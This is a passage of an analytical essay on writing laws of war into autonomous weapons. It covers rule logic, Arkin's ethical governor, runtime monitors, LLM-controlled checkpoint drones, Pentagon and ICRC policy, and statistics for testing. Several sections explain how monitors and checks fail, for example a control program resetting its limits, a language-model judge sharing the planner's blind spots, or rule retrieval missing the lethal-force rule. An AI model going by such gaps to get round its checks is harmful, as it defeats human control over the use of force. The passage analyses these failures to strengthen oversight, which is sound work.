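Once the rules are in this form, a program can also search them for conflicts. Suppose a commander adds an order that the sentry must fire on anyone who crosses the wire. The search will find the case of a man who crosses it with his hands up, where one rule requires the sentry to fire and another forbids it. The drafters can then decide which rule takes precedence while nobody is in danger.

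Even carefully drafted rules benefit from a search for gaps and contradictions. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a standard file of rules for AI agents, in which each rule allows an action, denies it or refers it to a person. One sample card governs an agent that makes bank payments. Its printed rules allow low-risk payments of up to £2,000 to familiar payees and refer payments of £1,000 or more to new ones. None covers an otherwise unremarkable payment of £500 to a new payee. If the bank has flagged a familiar payee's account as a mule account (one that criminals use to move money), one rule can allow the payment while another denies it. The full card may resolve both cases, but none of the automatic checks described in the paper looks for uncovered cases or contradictory rules.

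The blanket prohibition closes such gaps for a weapon. Mavračić also has a sample card for planning military drone missions, which denies autonomous use of force outright and refers target designation to people. A third card, for medical triage, refers a patient to a clinician whenever vital signs are missing, which is often a better response to "unknown" than doing nothing.

None of this helps the sentry recognize hostile intent. A drafter could define it as approaching while armed and not stopping when warned. That definition includes a hard-of-hearing farmer who walks up carrying a shotgun, and leaves out an unarmed man running towards a parked truck bomb. Adding conditions fixes some cases, but each new condition needs its own definition. The inferred and evaluative predicates in *Garner* raise the same difficulty.

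The alternative is to keep "hostile intent" as a single predicate and let a person or a trained detector set its value. In Kunar, soldiers believed that girls cutting grass were insurgents. If hostile intent had been set to true, the encoded rule would have permitted that attack without any error in its logic.

Someone also has to choose the scores at which each predicate becomes true, false or unknown, and the right scores differ between predicates. A sentry might treat hostile intent as true only when its probability is at least 95%. It should treat surrender as false only when the probability of surrender is very small, perhaps below 1%. If the sentry required only 95% certainty for both, it could fire on someone despite a 5% chance that they were surrendering.

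### Arkin's ethical governor

The best-known attempt to build such rules into a robot is the ethical governor, which Arkin's laboratory at Georgia Tech developed with US Army funding in the late 2000s. It is software that sits between the program that proposes an action and the hardware that would carry it out. Its name comes from James Watt's governor, which kept steam engines running within safe limits.

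The governor receives the proposed action, a description of the scene with a certainty for each possible target, and a list of constraints. Each constraint is either a prohibition or an obligation, and has a logical formula, a plain-language explanation for the operator, and a switch that turns it on or off. One sample constraint protects cultural property, and its formula is true when the machine has identified a target close to a cultural landmark. Constraints from the laws of war go into a long-term store, and the design requires two people to authorize any change to them. Constraints from the rules of engagement go into a short-term store that planners fill for each mission.

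The governor first checks that the identification of the target has passed the mission's threshold. It then tests the active prohibitions and blocks the attack if any is true. If none is true, it checks for obligations to use force, and unless at least one applies, the robot holds fire and carries on with its mission. If the attack passes both tests, the governor searches for the way of attacking that would do the least collateral harm. It repeats these checks every time the robot's control program proposes an action. If a target has surrendered, the governor reclassifies the person as a noncombatant and notifies friendly forces to take them prisoner.

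Requiring an obligation before the robot can fire gives the same protection as a blanket prohibition, since the robot never fires merely because no rule forbids it. But rules of engagement often state what soldiers *may* do, and a soldier who may fire can decide against it. The governor has no category for force that is permitted but optional, so planners would have to rewrite each permission as a duty to attack, or the robot could never act on it.

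The effect of missing information also varies by rule. Doubt about a target's identity blocks an attack, but the formula for cultural property can only be true or false. If nobody has entered a small mosque on the map, the formula is false and the prohibition does not apply.

Arkin's laboratory built a prototype of the governor and ran it in a robot simulator. The design assumes that sensors can distinguish combatants from noncombatants in the confusion of battle and report a level of certainty. Arkin and colleagues still use one of the early scenarios in a newer project that scores how ready such weapons are for use. In it, an armed drone finds an enemy convoy between a hospital, an apartment building and a parked taxi. The scenario stipulates that the drone has already identified the convoy as the enemy's, so the governor has to reason about the hard problem of harm to the people nearby,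 but not about discrimination.

### Proving things about a mission before launch

Brutzman and colleagues, from the US Naval Postgraduate School and the defence company Raytheon, check the mission plan in advance. A planner writes the mission as a chart of goals, such as searching an area or taking a water sample. Three arrows can lead from each goal: one for success, one for a failure that the robot cannot recover from, and one for a constraint, meaning that the robot has recognized that carrying on would break an ethical rule. Constraints are separate from failures because they often call for a different response. A drone with a dead engine has to abort, while a drone that finds a lifeboat where it expected a warship might stay and call its commander.

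Software then translates the chart into an ontology, a formal vocabulary that defines vehicles, goals, constraints and the relations between them. A reasoning program uses the ontology to prove that the assigned vehicles can carry out every goal, that no path through the chart lets a vehicle ignore a constraint, and that at least one path might succeed. Early versions restricted loops in the chart because loops made proofs difficult. Later versions allow loops with a time limit, so every mission still ends.

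A commander could use such a proof to confirm that no branch of a plan leads to lethal force unless a person is consulted first. Reading a long operations order gives weaker assurance, because a reader may overlook a branch.

For each vehicle and constraint, the ontology can record that the vehicle "can identify" an imminent violation, but it doesn't describe how the vehicle would do so. The proofs take this record as given. Brutzman and colleagues acknowledge that they abstract away the conditions that signal a violation, and that they assume a robot can interpret its situation well enough to notice one. If a planner wrongly records that a drone can identify surrender, the proof still succeeds.

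The ontology language, a web standard called OWL, causes a less obvious problem because it does not treat a missing fact as false. If every mission must have a commander and the planner forgets to name one, the reasoning program may infer that an unnamed commander exists and report no error. OWL also allows different names to refer to the same person. If a mission may have only one commander and the plan names two, the program may infer that the two are the same person. A missing fact can therefore help a faulty plan pass in OWL, whereas in the sentry's formula it blocks force. Brutzman and colleagues are exploring another language to avoid these effects.

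Their approach has a longer practical history than most. It grew out of sea trials with underwater robots, and they have built a simulator in which planners can rehearse missions. Neither the trials nor the simulator tests whether a robot can recognize the people the constraints protect.

### Rules with exceptions, checked during operation

The most thorough recent test of machine-readable rules involves a robot that helps diabetic patients with diet and exercise. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) write the robot's rules in a format called SLEEC, for "social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural". Each rule has a default and a list of exceptions, which logicians call defeaters. For example, if a patient asks for food outside mealtimes, the robot must explain why not, unless the patient's glucose is low,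 in which case it must give an approved snack and inform the nurse.

Separate software monitors the robot's readings, evaluates the rules and orders the required action, which replaces whatever the robot had planned. Its model of the rules can include invariants, statements that must hold at all times. One invariant is that the robot must never have orders to open a door and to close it at the same time.

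De Sanctis and colleagues tested nine rules in 750 randomly generated situations. The software ordered the expected action every time, with an average delay of 76 milliseconds. The time needed for the logic itself grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses but stayed under 20 milliseconds for rule sets as large as those in published work.

In those tests, the researchers entered conditions such as "the patient is asleep" directly, so no camera had to detect them. They also based the expected answers on the same reading of the rules that they had programmed. The perfect score shows that the code matches that reading, but not that the rules themselves are sound.

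In the published code, an exception counts only if all the earlier exceptions in the rule are also true. Under one rule, the robot shows the next exercise unless the patient did too few repetitions, in which case it encourages the patient. If it has already given encouragement, it instead asks what the patient wants, and if the patient also has physical problems, it stops and alerts the nurse. When a patient completes every repetition but hurts a knee, the last exception doesn't apply, so the robot shows the next exercise. De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order to avoid needless interruptions, and they leave severe problems to other parts of the robot's software.

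A drafter who copied that format for a sentry might write, "Fire on anyone with hostile intent, unless a bystander is in danger, unless the person is surrendering." Under the published code, surrender would protect someone only if a bystander were also in danger. If the sentry had marked a man as hostile and he then surrendered with no bystanders nearby, the sentry would still fire under this rule. Few English speakers would read the sentence that way. The drafter could fix it by joining the two exceptions with "or", but someone would first have to notice the error, and tests generated from the same reading would not reveal it.

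Four academic experts who reviewed the care robot's rules in interviews found mistakes and suggested new rules and exceptions, including one for a patient who wants the door closed for privacy in a room that is too warm. De Sanctis and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the rules are complete, and that a robot with an incomplete set may behave unacceptably without triggering any of them.

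### Giving the rules to a language model

A language model can take rules as ordinary text, so nobody has to translate them into logic. Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues (2026) put small models in charge of simulated drones and ground robots at a checkpoint with four gates (*A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration*).

One of the 30 rules prohibits lethal or violent force unless sensor evidence confirms hostile intent, which still requires a judgement about intent. Another limits the machines to observing and reporting if noncombatants may be present. A third requires them to default to defensive monitoring when someone's intent is ambiguous, which is a prose version of the "unknown" value.

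A search program selects the three rules that best match the wording of each command. The model receives these rules with the positions and status of the machines, and returns a list of actions. The same model, with different instructions, then acts as a "judge" and checks the actions against the rules, so it may miss the same things it missed when planning them.

Four open models received the same ten commands. Gemma-2B, the smallest, succeeded on all ten. LLaMA-3.1-8B succeeded on eight according to the judge, and on seven when every required action and rule had to be exactly right. The results for each type of command imply that the judge counted nine successes for Mistral-7B and two for Qwen-2.5-7B.

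After ten successes in ten attempts, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. More importantly, no command asked for lethal force. The only command that explicitly tried to make the models break a rule told them to send every machine to the east gate, which would have left the other gates unguarded. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that a model can keep four gates covered, but almost no evidence that it would refuse an unlawful order to shoot.

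The search program may be the weakest part of the design. It scores each rule partly by how many words the rule shares with the command and partly by how similar the two texts are. An order to "fire on the man at the north gate" shares no words with the rule on lethal force, but it shares "at" and "gate" with the rule about keeping every gate covered, so the model could receive the order without the rule that matters most. There are only 30 short rules, so the designers could have supplied all of them every time.

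All four models are small and far behind the leading models of late 2026, which would probably handle these ten commands easily. A better model still could not be checked exhaustively, as the list of 27 cases can, because nobody can list every way of phrasing an order, and a model that obeys a rule under one phrasing may break it under another. The four models would also be too slow for a sentry under fire, since the average mission took between 4 and 7 seconds on a desktop processor.

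A language model may be more useful while people are still drafting the rules. De Sanctis and colleagues cite work that combines language models with automated reasoning to help people write SLEEC rules and check their consistency. A mistake at that stage does little harm if a lawyer reviews the result.

### Rules of engagement as executable clauses

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) proposes giving machine-readable rules the legal standing of an order. It describes a general system for tying AI agents to a legally responsible person or organization, and briefly applies it to defence. A planner writes the mission in the usual format for operations orders and adds clauses that a machine can run. Each clause pairs a paragraph of the order with a fixed rule that states when it applies, what act it permits or forbids, and any notice it requires. When an officer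 approves the order, the text and the code come into force together. A component called the legal interlock then checks each act before the machine performs it, and allows it, denies it, or escalates it to a named commander.

When engineers translate an order into code, the two may differ, and it may then be unclear which one the officer approved. Under the pairing scheme, the officer approves both, and the system records the officer's name. The order and the code may still differ in meaning, and an officer who cannot read the code still has to trust whoever wrote it.

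Blycha and colleagues have not tested the system on a military machine. Their main defence example is a fictional search-and-rescue drone in the mountains. The drone carries some of its clauses on board, so it can block a forbidden manoeuvre even without a radio link. They leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper, and list formal specification and empirical validation among their open questions.

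They would also turn the commander's intent into clauses, which may be the hardest part of their proposal. Commander's intent is a short statement of what an operation is meant to achieve. It guides subordinates when the plan no longer fits the situation, but a fixed rule covers only the circumstances its drafter foresaw. The machine can refer other cases to an officer, but only while it can reach one who has time to answer.

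### Can a machine follow a law?

In *LAWS and the Law* (2022), Schieman, who teaches at the US Military Academy, argues that following a law is much harder than advocates of law-abiding lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) think. Schieman identifies three obstacles.

One difficulty is that the rules vary so much. Some are almost as concrete as a computer command, and others are nearly as abstract as "treat people with respect". Some require an act, some forbid one, and some only allow one. People tell these kinds of rules apart by intuition, but a programmer has to represent every difference explicitly.

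Another obstacle is the vagueness of legal language. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses in operations at sea or in the air. This duty can be severe or almost empty depending on how strictly "reasonable" is read, and the word's meaning varies with the norms of the community that uses it.

The last obstacle is that rules rarely apply alone, which Schieman calls the problem of global reasoning. The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid killing enemies "treacherously". A US Army manual of 1956 interprets this as a ban on assassination and on offering rewards for an enemy "dead or alive", an interpretation that a reader could hardly work out from the rule's wording. Rules can also favor different actions. The Geneva Conventions protect marked medical vehicles so that the wounded can get care. Rules of engagement in counter-insurgency campaigns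 have often let soldiers attack unmarked vehicles, even ones that seemed to be giving medical aid, because fighters used such vehicles to recover weapons. Applying both rules sensibly requires knowing why each exists.

Some of these obstacles are more serious than others for the methods above. Logic can handle a good deal of variety, and the sentry's three lines combine prohibitions with a permission and an exception. Current language models can probably explain the accepted reading of the Hague rule, because manuals and commentaries are widely available as text. Vagueness is harder to deal with, because someone still has to decide how much precaution is reasonable.

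The best reply, which Schieman sets out and partly accepts, is that commanders need machines whose conduct complies with the law, not machines that follow it in this demanding sense. A machine trained on many examples of lawful conduct might comply without containing any statement of the law, and everyone in a war might be better off with such machines than with human soldiers.

Schieman answers that a machine trained this way would at best learn an approximation of the rule that deliberately attacking civilians is always illegal, and nobody could inspect the machine to find out how close the approximation was. Learned systems are also brittle, whereas people apply a law to cases they have never seen. Schieman adds that criminal liability depends on why people act as well as what they do. That point matters less here, because the defendant would be a person who built or used the weapon.

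An explicit rule can still depend on approximate learning. In the sentry's first formula, the predicate "surrendering" blocks force every time it is true, but in practice a detector trained on examples would set its value. The ban would not protect a surrendering person whom the detector wrongly marks as still fighting. Schieman's objection to learned rules therefore applies to learned predicates as well. Explicit rules are still worth having because people can read them, argue about them and correct them. But they cannot replace evidence of how the whole machine behaves towards people who surrender in ways its designers did not expect.

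## Limits on targets, place and time, and human approval

A military can limit an autonomous weapon to situations that require little legal judgement, instead of writing that judgement into software. Phalanx, for example, has no rule for recognizing surrender because its crew switch it on against missiles and aircraft at sea. People answer most of the legal questions beforehand, and the weapon only has to stay within the conditions under which those answers are correct.

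### Five limits

A commander can restrict an autonomous weapon in five main ways. Checking three of them requires only a clock, a counter or a position fix, while checking the other two depends on perception.

| Limit | How the machine checks it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Clock | The commander's information was already old at launch |
| Number of attacks | Count | Each weapon in a group uses its full allowance |
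| Area | Position | A bus drives into the area |
| Type of target | Perception | The detector labels the bus a tank |
| No civilians present | Perception | The detector misses people indoors |

Time limits matter because information goes out of date. In Tan's example of a drone swarm, the brigade launched the drones 20 minutes after aerial reconnaissance had found the tanks, which scattered before the drones arrived. The time limit should therefore run from the last observation of the area. If a reconnaissance flight ended an hour before launch, a weapon with a 20-minute limit counted from launch may act on information that is 80 minutes old.

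A limit on the number of attacks caps the harm a faulty weapon can do, but only if it covers the whole group of weapons. Twenty drones limited to three attacks each could still make 60. In 2003, two different Patriot batteries shot down friendly jets ten days apart, so a limit of one attack per battery would not have prevented either loss.

Restricting the area keeps a weapon away from towns, and it can also make the weapon's detections more reliable by raising the base rate, which is the share of vehicles in the area that are real targets. Suppose a detector finds 90% of armoured vehicles, its intended targets, and wrongly flags 1% of other vehicles. In a stretch of desert where half the vehicles are armoured, about 99% of the vehicles it flags are real targets. On a road where one vehicle in 200 is armoured, only about 31% are.

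None of these checks can correct a bad target list. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a mistaken US strike on a girls' school early in the war with Iran. American data listed the school as a military facility, reportedly because nobody had updated the data. A weapon sent there could have passed every check of position, time and number.

The absence of civilians is the hardest condition to confirm, because it requires establishing that the machine has missed nobody. If a detector has a 95% chance of finding each person, and its misses are independent, it will overlook at least one person in a group of ten about 40% of the time. Commanders can instead limit the system to places where they expect no civilians, such as open sea or an evacuated zone. This works better at sea, since some people usually stay behind when a town is evacuated.

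### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor is separate software that checks a system's actions against fixed limits while the system operates. Arkin's ethical governor is an ambitious example, since it also tests legal conditions such as whether a target is near a cultural landmark. A simpler monitor compares a few measurements with limits the commander sets before launch.

Each time the control program proposes an attack, the monitor works out where and when the weapon would strike and how many attacks that would make in total. It passes the command on only if every figure is available and within its limit. Otherwise, it blocks the attack, and the machine does whatever its designers chose for that situation, such as flying home or asking an operator for instructions.

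The time limit has to be checked against the moment of impact. A drone with 30 seconds left before the limit and 40 seconds to fly would hit its target too late. Distance limits also need a margin. If the weapon's estimate of its position can be off by 50 metres, and its fragments can injure people 100 metres away, the monitor should block attacks on any target within 150 metres of the boundary.

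Engineers cannot test a neural network on every image it might receive, but they can thoroughly check the monitor, a short program that compares numbers, and sometimes prove it correct. The monitor is useful only if the control program cannot change the limits or reset the count. It also needs its own way of finding the system's position, because if both programs rely on the same faulty receiver, the monitor could allow an attack in the wrong place.

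If the monitor blocks all attacks when the weapon's position is unknown, an enemy can disarm the weapon by jamming satellite navigation. Armies therefore have a reason to let the weapon continue on an estimated position, even though the error in that estimate grows the longer it flies. For a gun that protects a ship, blocking fire may be more dangerous than allowing it.

The White House memorandum of June 2026 tells agencies to ensure that no company can disable a military AI system, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. A manufacturer could still build in a fixed limit on the system's use of force if the government accepts it, but would have difficulty keeping a remote switch to enforce a limit.

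A monitor that checks only time, place and number cannot distinguish a tank from a bus at the point of impact. Designers could add a second detector, but the monitor would no longer be simple, and two detectors trained on the same images may make the same mistakes.

### The Red Cross position

Since 2021 the ICRC has urged states to adopt limits like these as law. It calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects users cannot adequately predict. For other autonomous weapons, it recommends restricting targets to objects that are military by nature and limiting the duration, area and scale of use. It also recommends that armies use them only where there are no civilians, and only under the supervision of a person who can intervene and switch them off. By 2023, according to Human Rights Watch, dozens of countries had expressed interest in a treaty banning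 autonomous weapons that target people.

The ICRC proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people. One argument against this ban is that militaries already let machines choose targets by their signatures. Harpy attacks radars this way, and few governments object. That is a good argument against banning every autonomous weapon, but opponents of the ICRC's narrower ban would have to show that people have signatures as reliable as a radar's. Even a uniform is not that reliable, because a soldier who surrenders is still wearing it.

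Separating objects from people as targets also has weaknesses, because an attack on an object can kill people. A missile that correctly recognizes a tank also kills the crew, even if they are climbing out with their hands up. The drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia was looking for fuel canisters.

Restricting targets to objects that are military by nature would rule out fuel canisters and the pickup trucks that many armed groups use. In some wars, the weapon would then have almost nothing to attack. Armies will see that as a serious drawback, but in those same wars a weapon without the restriction would most often attack the wrong truck.

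The restriction also makes a weapon easier to inspect. An inspector can read the library of signals stored in a weapon like Harpy and confirm that it contains only radar signals. A neural network has no such list, so an inspector would have to examine what its trainers labelled as targets and then test what the network responds to.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The United States does not ban targeting people with autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and rewrote in 2023, determines which weapons need special approval. Its central requirement is that designers let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

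Weapons must also complete their engagements within a period and an area "consistent with commander and operator intentions". Otherwise they must stop or get further input from an operator. Scharre (2023), in *NOTEWORTHY*, points out that the limit on area was new in 2023 and concludes that the Pentagon cannot field weapons without bounds in time and geography. This reading deserves weight because Scharre led the group that drafted the original directive. But the directive sets no maximum, so a weapon could search a whole province for a month if its commander intended that.

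Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before fielding. Among other things, the officials must verify that the design accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets. A substantial change to the algorithms, the targets or the expected environment requires a new review, so a weapon approved for the desert could need one before it is used in snow.

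Autonomous weapons can be exempt from the Pentagon's senior review only for attacks on objects. The exemption covers supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against fast or massed attacks. In 2023 the Pentagon extended it to supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. It also dropped a condition that people be stationed with the weapon, where they could shut it down by hand. In urgent cases the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review at the request of any one of the senior officials involved.

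Outsiders cannot judge how strict the review is in practice. Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to tell DefenseScoop (2023) whether any autonomous weapon had received approval.

The phrase about human judgment has no agreed definition. Tan explains that it does not require constant control of the weapon. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, it includes a person determining that the weapon will be used carefully and lawfully. In 2016 the United States told the United Nations that the wording was deliberately flexible, because the right level of judgment depends on the setting. Human Rights Watch thinks the 2023 revision missed an opportunity to clarify it. Many campaigners prefer "meaningful human control", which Tan considers just as ambiguous. The Cove, an Australian Army website, counts three different official wordings among Australia's military partners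 alone.

Even officials have misread the directive. In 2026 a Defense Department official told NOTUS that under it a human operator had always been "in the loop" when the military used autonomous capabilities. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, had already found no requirement for a human in the loop in the 2012 version or any other Pentagon policy, and the 2023 version did not add one. A former official whose office rewrote the directive recalls in War on the Rocks that many people inside the Pentagon mistakenly believed autonomous weapons were prohibited.

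The Pentagon's requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" is reasonably flexible, since a crew facing a missile has seconds to decide and a planner studying a building may have days. But the word "appropriate" is too vague to test a weapon against. The Pentagon could keep the phrase and still require each review to record who approves an attack, at what point, and with what information.

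The update the White House ordered was due in early September 2026. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary that a rushed revision might shorten testing or reduce human judgment. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version, was less worried because he expected the military to insist on reliable weapons. He still wanted Congress to legislate. A Senate committee's draft defense bill would write the existing phrase into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

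### Approval, veto and advance approval

Each of the three common forms of human control could satisfy the phrase in some setting. A person "in the loop" approves each attack, while a person "on the loop" supervises and can veto an attack. Under advance approval, a commander approves a class of targets, an area and a period, and may have no further role.

Approval and veto differ most when the person does not answer. Suppose a machine picks five targets a minute and a person needs 20 seconds to check each one, so the person can check only three. If the machine needs approval, it does not attack the other two, but if the person has only a veto, it attacks them unchecked. A veto suits defending a ship against incoming missiles, where an unchecked target is probably real and waiting may get people killed. When the targets are people, a wrongful attack is usually worse than failing to attack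 a real target, which favours requiring approval.

The same hardware can often work with or without human approval of each target. The manufacturer Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an "operator on the loop", according to Tan. But in a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive described an operator who had to make the final decision on every target.

Both forms also need a working radio link while the weapon is in the air. In June 2025 Ukrainian operators selected targets on Russian airfields on their screens, and their drones could continue after losing the signal. Ukrainian intelligence says that Russia's V2U drone, in use since February 2025, can find and attack targets without an operator. Jamming therefore pushes armies towards approving attacks in advance, even if they would prefer another form of control.

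Evidence from real systems suggests that a human veto is weakest under time pressure. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado had about a minute to reject the software's mistake and did not do so. The reviewers at Kenwood High School, who had a picture to examine and faced no missile threat, overruled the false gun alert within two minutes.

Targeting staff may have even less time. Lavender and Maven reportedly left some users less than a minute per target. NOTUS reported that Anthropic's Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign. That averages about one attack every 86 seconds. Many people can review targets at once, however, so this average does not measure how long anyone spent on each.

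People may also trust the machine too much. In Paul Taylor's dispatch experiment, a false report of a gun more than doubled the share of officers who shot a man holding a phone. This evidence is indirect because Taylor tested a dispatcher's words, not software, but a red box marked "armed" might influence an operator similarly.

Human approval is a poor measure of safety because reviewers can differ widely in how many mistakes they catch. If a machine proposes 1,000 targets and 100 are wrong, a careful reviewer who catches 80% of the mistakes approves 20 wrong targets, while a hurried one who catches 20% approves 80.

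Advance approval gives the commander more time to think, but nobody can take account of what happens after launch, so it depends heavily on the limits on targets, place and time. If a unit has just surveyed a small area and found three enemy radars and nothing similar, approving an attack on any radar there in the next ten minutes comes close to verifying each target, whereas approving an attack on any radar in a large region over a whole day does not.

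### The November 2026 conference in Geneva

Governments have discussed such limits for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). In 2023 these governments told a group of experts to draft elements of an agreement "without prejudging its nature". Two years later, 42 countries called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. The number had risen to more than 70 by this September, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

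Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty, counted 98 states in support of a legally binding agreement halfway through the November conference (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). A majority was not enough, because the convention works by consensus and any member can block a decision.

According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, most states backed a proposal early in the week to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By about two o'clock on Saturday morning, 21 November, the draft said only that members would "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both had been removed. The members agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

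The drafting will continue until 2028, and the experts will recommend whether the result should be binding, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く*, 2026). The law of armed conflict still applies, but until then each government decides for itself how long an autonomous weapon may search, how far it may travel and whether it may target people.

Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people will have to negotiate outside the Geneva talks. They did so for landmines in 1997, with a treaty that neither the United States nor Russia has joined. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could set a standard for its members, but it would not bind the United States and Russia, which Løvold holds responsible for the outcome in Geneva.

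### The planned US Autonomous Warfare Command

The United States is meanwhile preparing to use such weapons on a larger scale. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). It would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*), and each service would set up its own component (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

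The Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet. Vincent (2026) obtained a memo of 30 November and reported on it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The memo tells officials to send the president a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027 and aims for initial operations by 1 October. Congress must authorize a new combatant command, but according to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

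The memo's mission statement is about building cheap uncrewed systems quickly and in large numbers. Directive 3000.09 covers combatant commands, so the new command would have to follow it. But large numbers make it harder to staff the approval of each attack. If 100 drones find targets within five minutes and a person needs 20 seconds to check each one, the command would need seven people doing nothing else to keep up.

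## Testing a system before it is used

When a manufacturer reports that its sentry gun has passed every test, this could mean any of three things. The first is that the software follows its rules, so the gun never fires while the variable "surrendering" is true. The second is that the camera and detector set that variable correctly. The third is that everything worked in conditions like those the gun will meet in service. An army needs all three claims to be true, and each needs its own evidence. Mathematical proof can come close to settling whether the software follows its rules, and repeated trials can show how often perception fails, but it is much harder to establish that the trials resembled a battlefield.

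### Proving that software obeys its rules

A test runs a program on some inputs, while a formal proof covers every possible input. Engineers write the required property in a mathematical language, describe the program in the same language, and derive the property from the description in logical steps. A small program called a proof checker then confirms each step.

Suppose a runtime monitor should allow attacks only in the first 20 minutes after launch, and its programmer stores the elapsed seconds in a 16-bit counter, which returns to zero after 65,535. After about 18 hours and 12 minutes the counter restarts, and the monitor allows attacks for another 20 minutes. Testers who run it for an afternoon will miss this fault, but an engineer who tries to prove that the monitor never allows a late attack will be unable to complete the proof, because the restart makes the claim false.

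In February 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers. The battery had been running for more than 100 hours, and a tiny rounding error in its clock had grown until the system looked for the missile in the wrong part of the sky.

Proofs used to take too much labor for most software. Verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a method that takes far less labor, in which the company's Claude model wrote proofs about 123 open-source software libraries. Claude started from existing fuzz tests, which are short programs that feed a library large amounts of random data to see whether it crashes. It turned each test into a claim about every possible input up to a size limit and then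 proved the claim, sometimes after repairing a bug.

The project covered 239 of these tests and took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs concern the compiled code that a processor runs, so nobody has to trust the compiler that produced it. Nobody has to trust Claude either. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that a language model does no harm by writing nonsense, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again.

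However, the guarantees apply only to inputs under 64 megabytes, to programs that do one thing at a time, and to a mathematical model of the processor and operating system. They rule out crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks in the code that the tests exercise, but not every bug in the libraries. A weapon whose software has all these guarantees could still fire at the wrong person.

Someone must also state what a weapon's software should do. Tolmach and Klaus argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that as proofs take less effort, the difficulty moves to writing the specification and modelling the system correctly. Their employer, Runtime Verification, sells help with this work, so they have an interest in saying so, but they are right. Claude could probably prove that the sentry gun obeys its raised-hands rule, but not that the rule covers everyone who surrenders.

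A proof about rules also takes the detector's output as given, so it does not protect a surrendering person whom the detector misses. Engineers can prove some facts about a neural network, for example that slightly brightening one photograph will not change the label the network gives it. They cannot prove that the network labels every photograph of a surrendering person correctly, because nobody can define in terms of pixels what all such photographs have in common.

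Proofs that take less work are still valuable to an army because they could remove faults like the restarting counter from runtime monitors. The army has to measure how well perception works, rather than prove it correct.

### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose a machine fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers who see a clean run want to know how large *p* could plausibly be. The usual convention is to take the value at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

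(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 300 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%. To show that it is below one in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, they need about 47,000 trials in total, and if two fail, they need about 63,000.

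A machine that only just meets the requirement, with a true failure rate of one in 10,000, has a 5% chance of getting through the test's 30,000 trials without an error. For a 90% chance, its designers must get the true failure rate down to about one in 285,000, nearly 30 times lower than the army asked for.

A manufacturer might instead repeat the test until the machine passes. A machine with a 5% chance of passing will pass at least once in 14 attempts about half the time, and a buyer who sees only the successful run will think the machine met the standard. This is another reason to make manufacturers register their tests in advance. If engineers change the software after a failure, the earlier trials tested a different program, so strictly the count of trials should start again.

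The trials must also match the claim. Thirty thousand trials with unarmed people can put an upper limit on the false positive rate, but measuring how often the system misses a gun requires separate trials with armed people. An average can also hide conditions in which the system fails more often. If testers spread 30,000 trials evenly over 30 combinations of weather, light and distance, each combination gets 1,000, and a result with no failures shows only that the failure rate in snow at dusk, for example, is below 0.3%.

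Testers who use video can easily overcount their trials. Suppose they film 100 people and take 300 frames of each, for a total of 30,000 frames. If the detector misreads a man's phone in one frame, it will probably misread it in the next. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of observations by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of frames per person and *r* measures how strongly errors on the same person are correlated, from 0 to 1. If *r* is 0.5, the 30,000 frames count as about 200 independent trials. A test with no failures would then put an upper bound of about 1.5% on the failure rate, which is 150 times the figure the testers wanted.

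### When identical machines fail together

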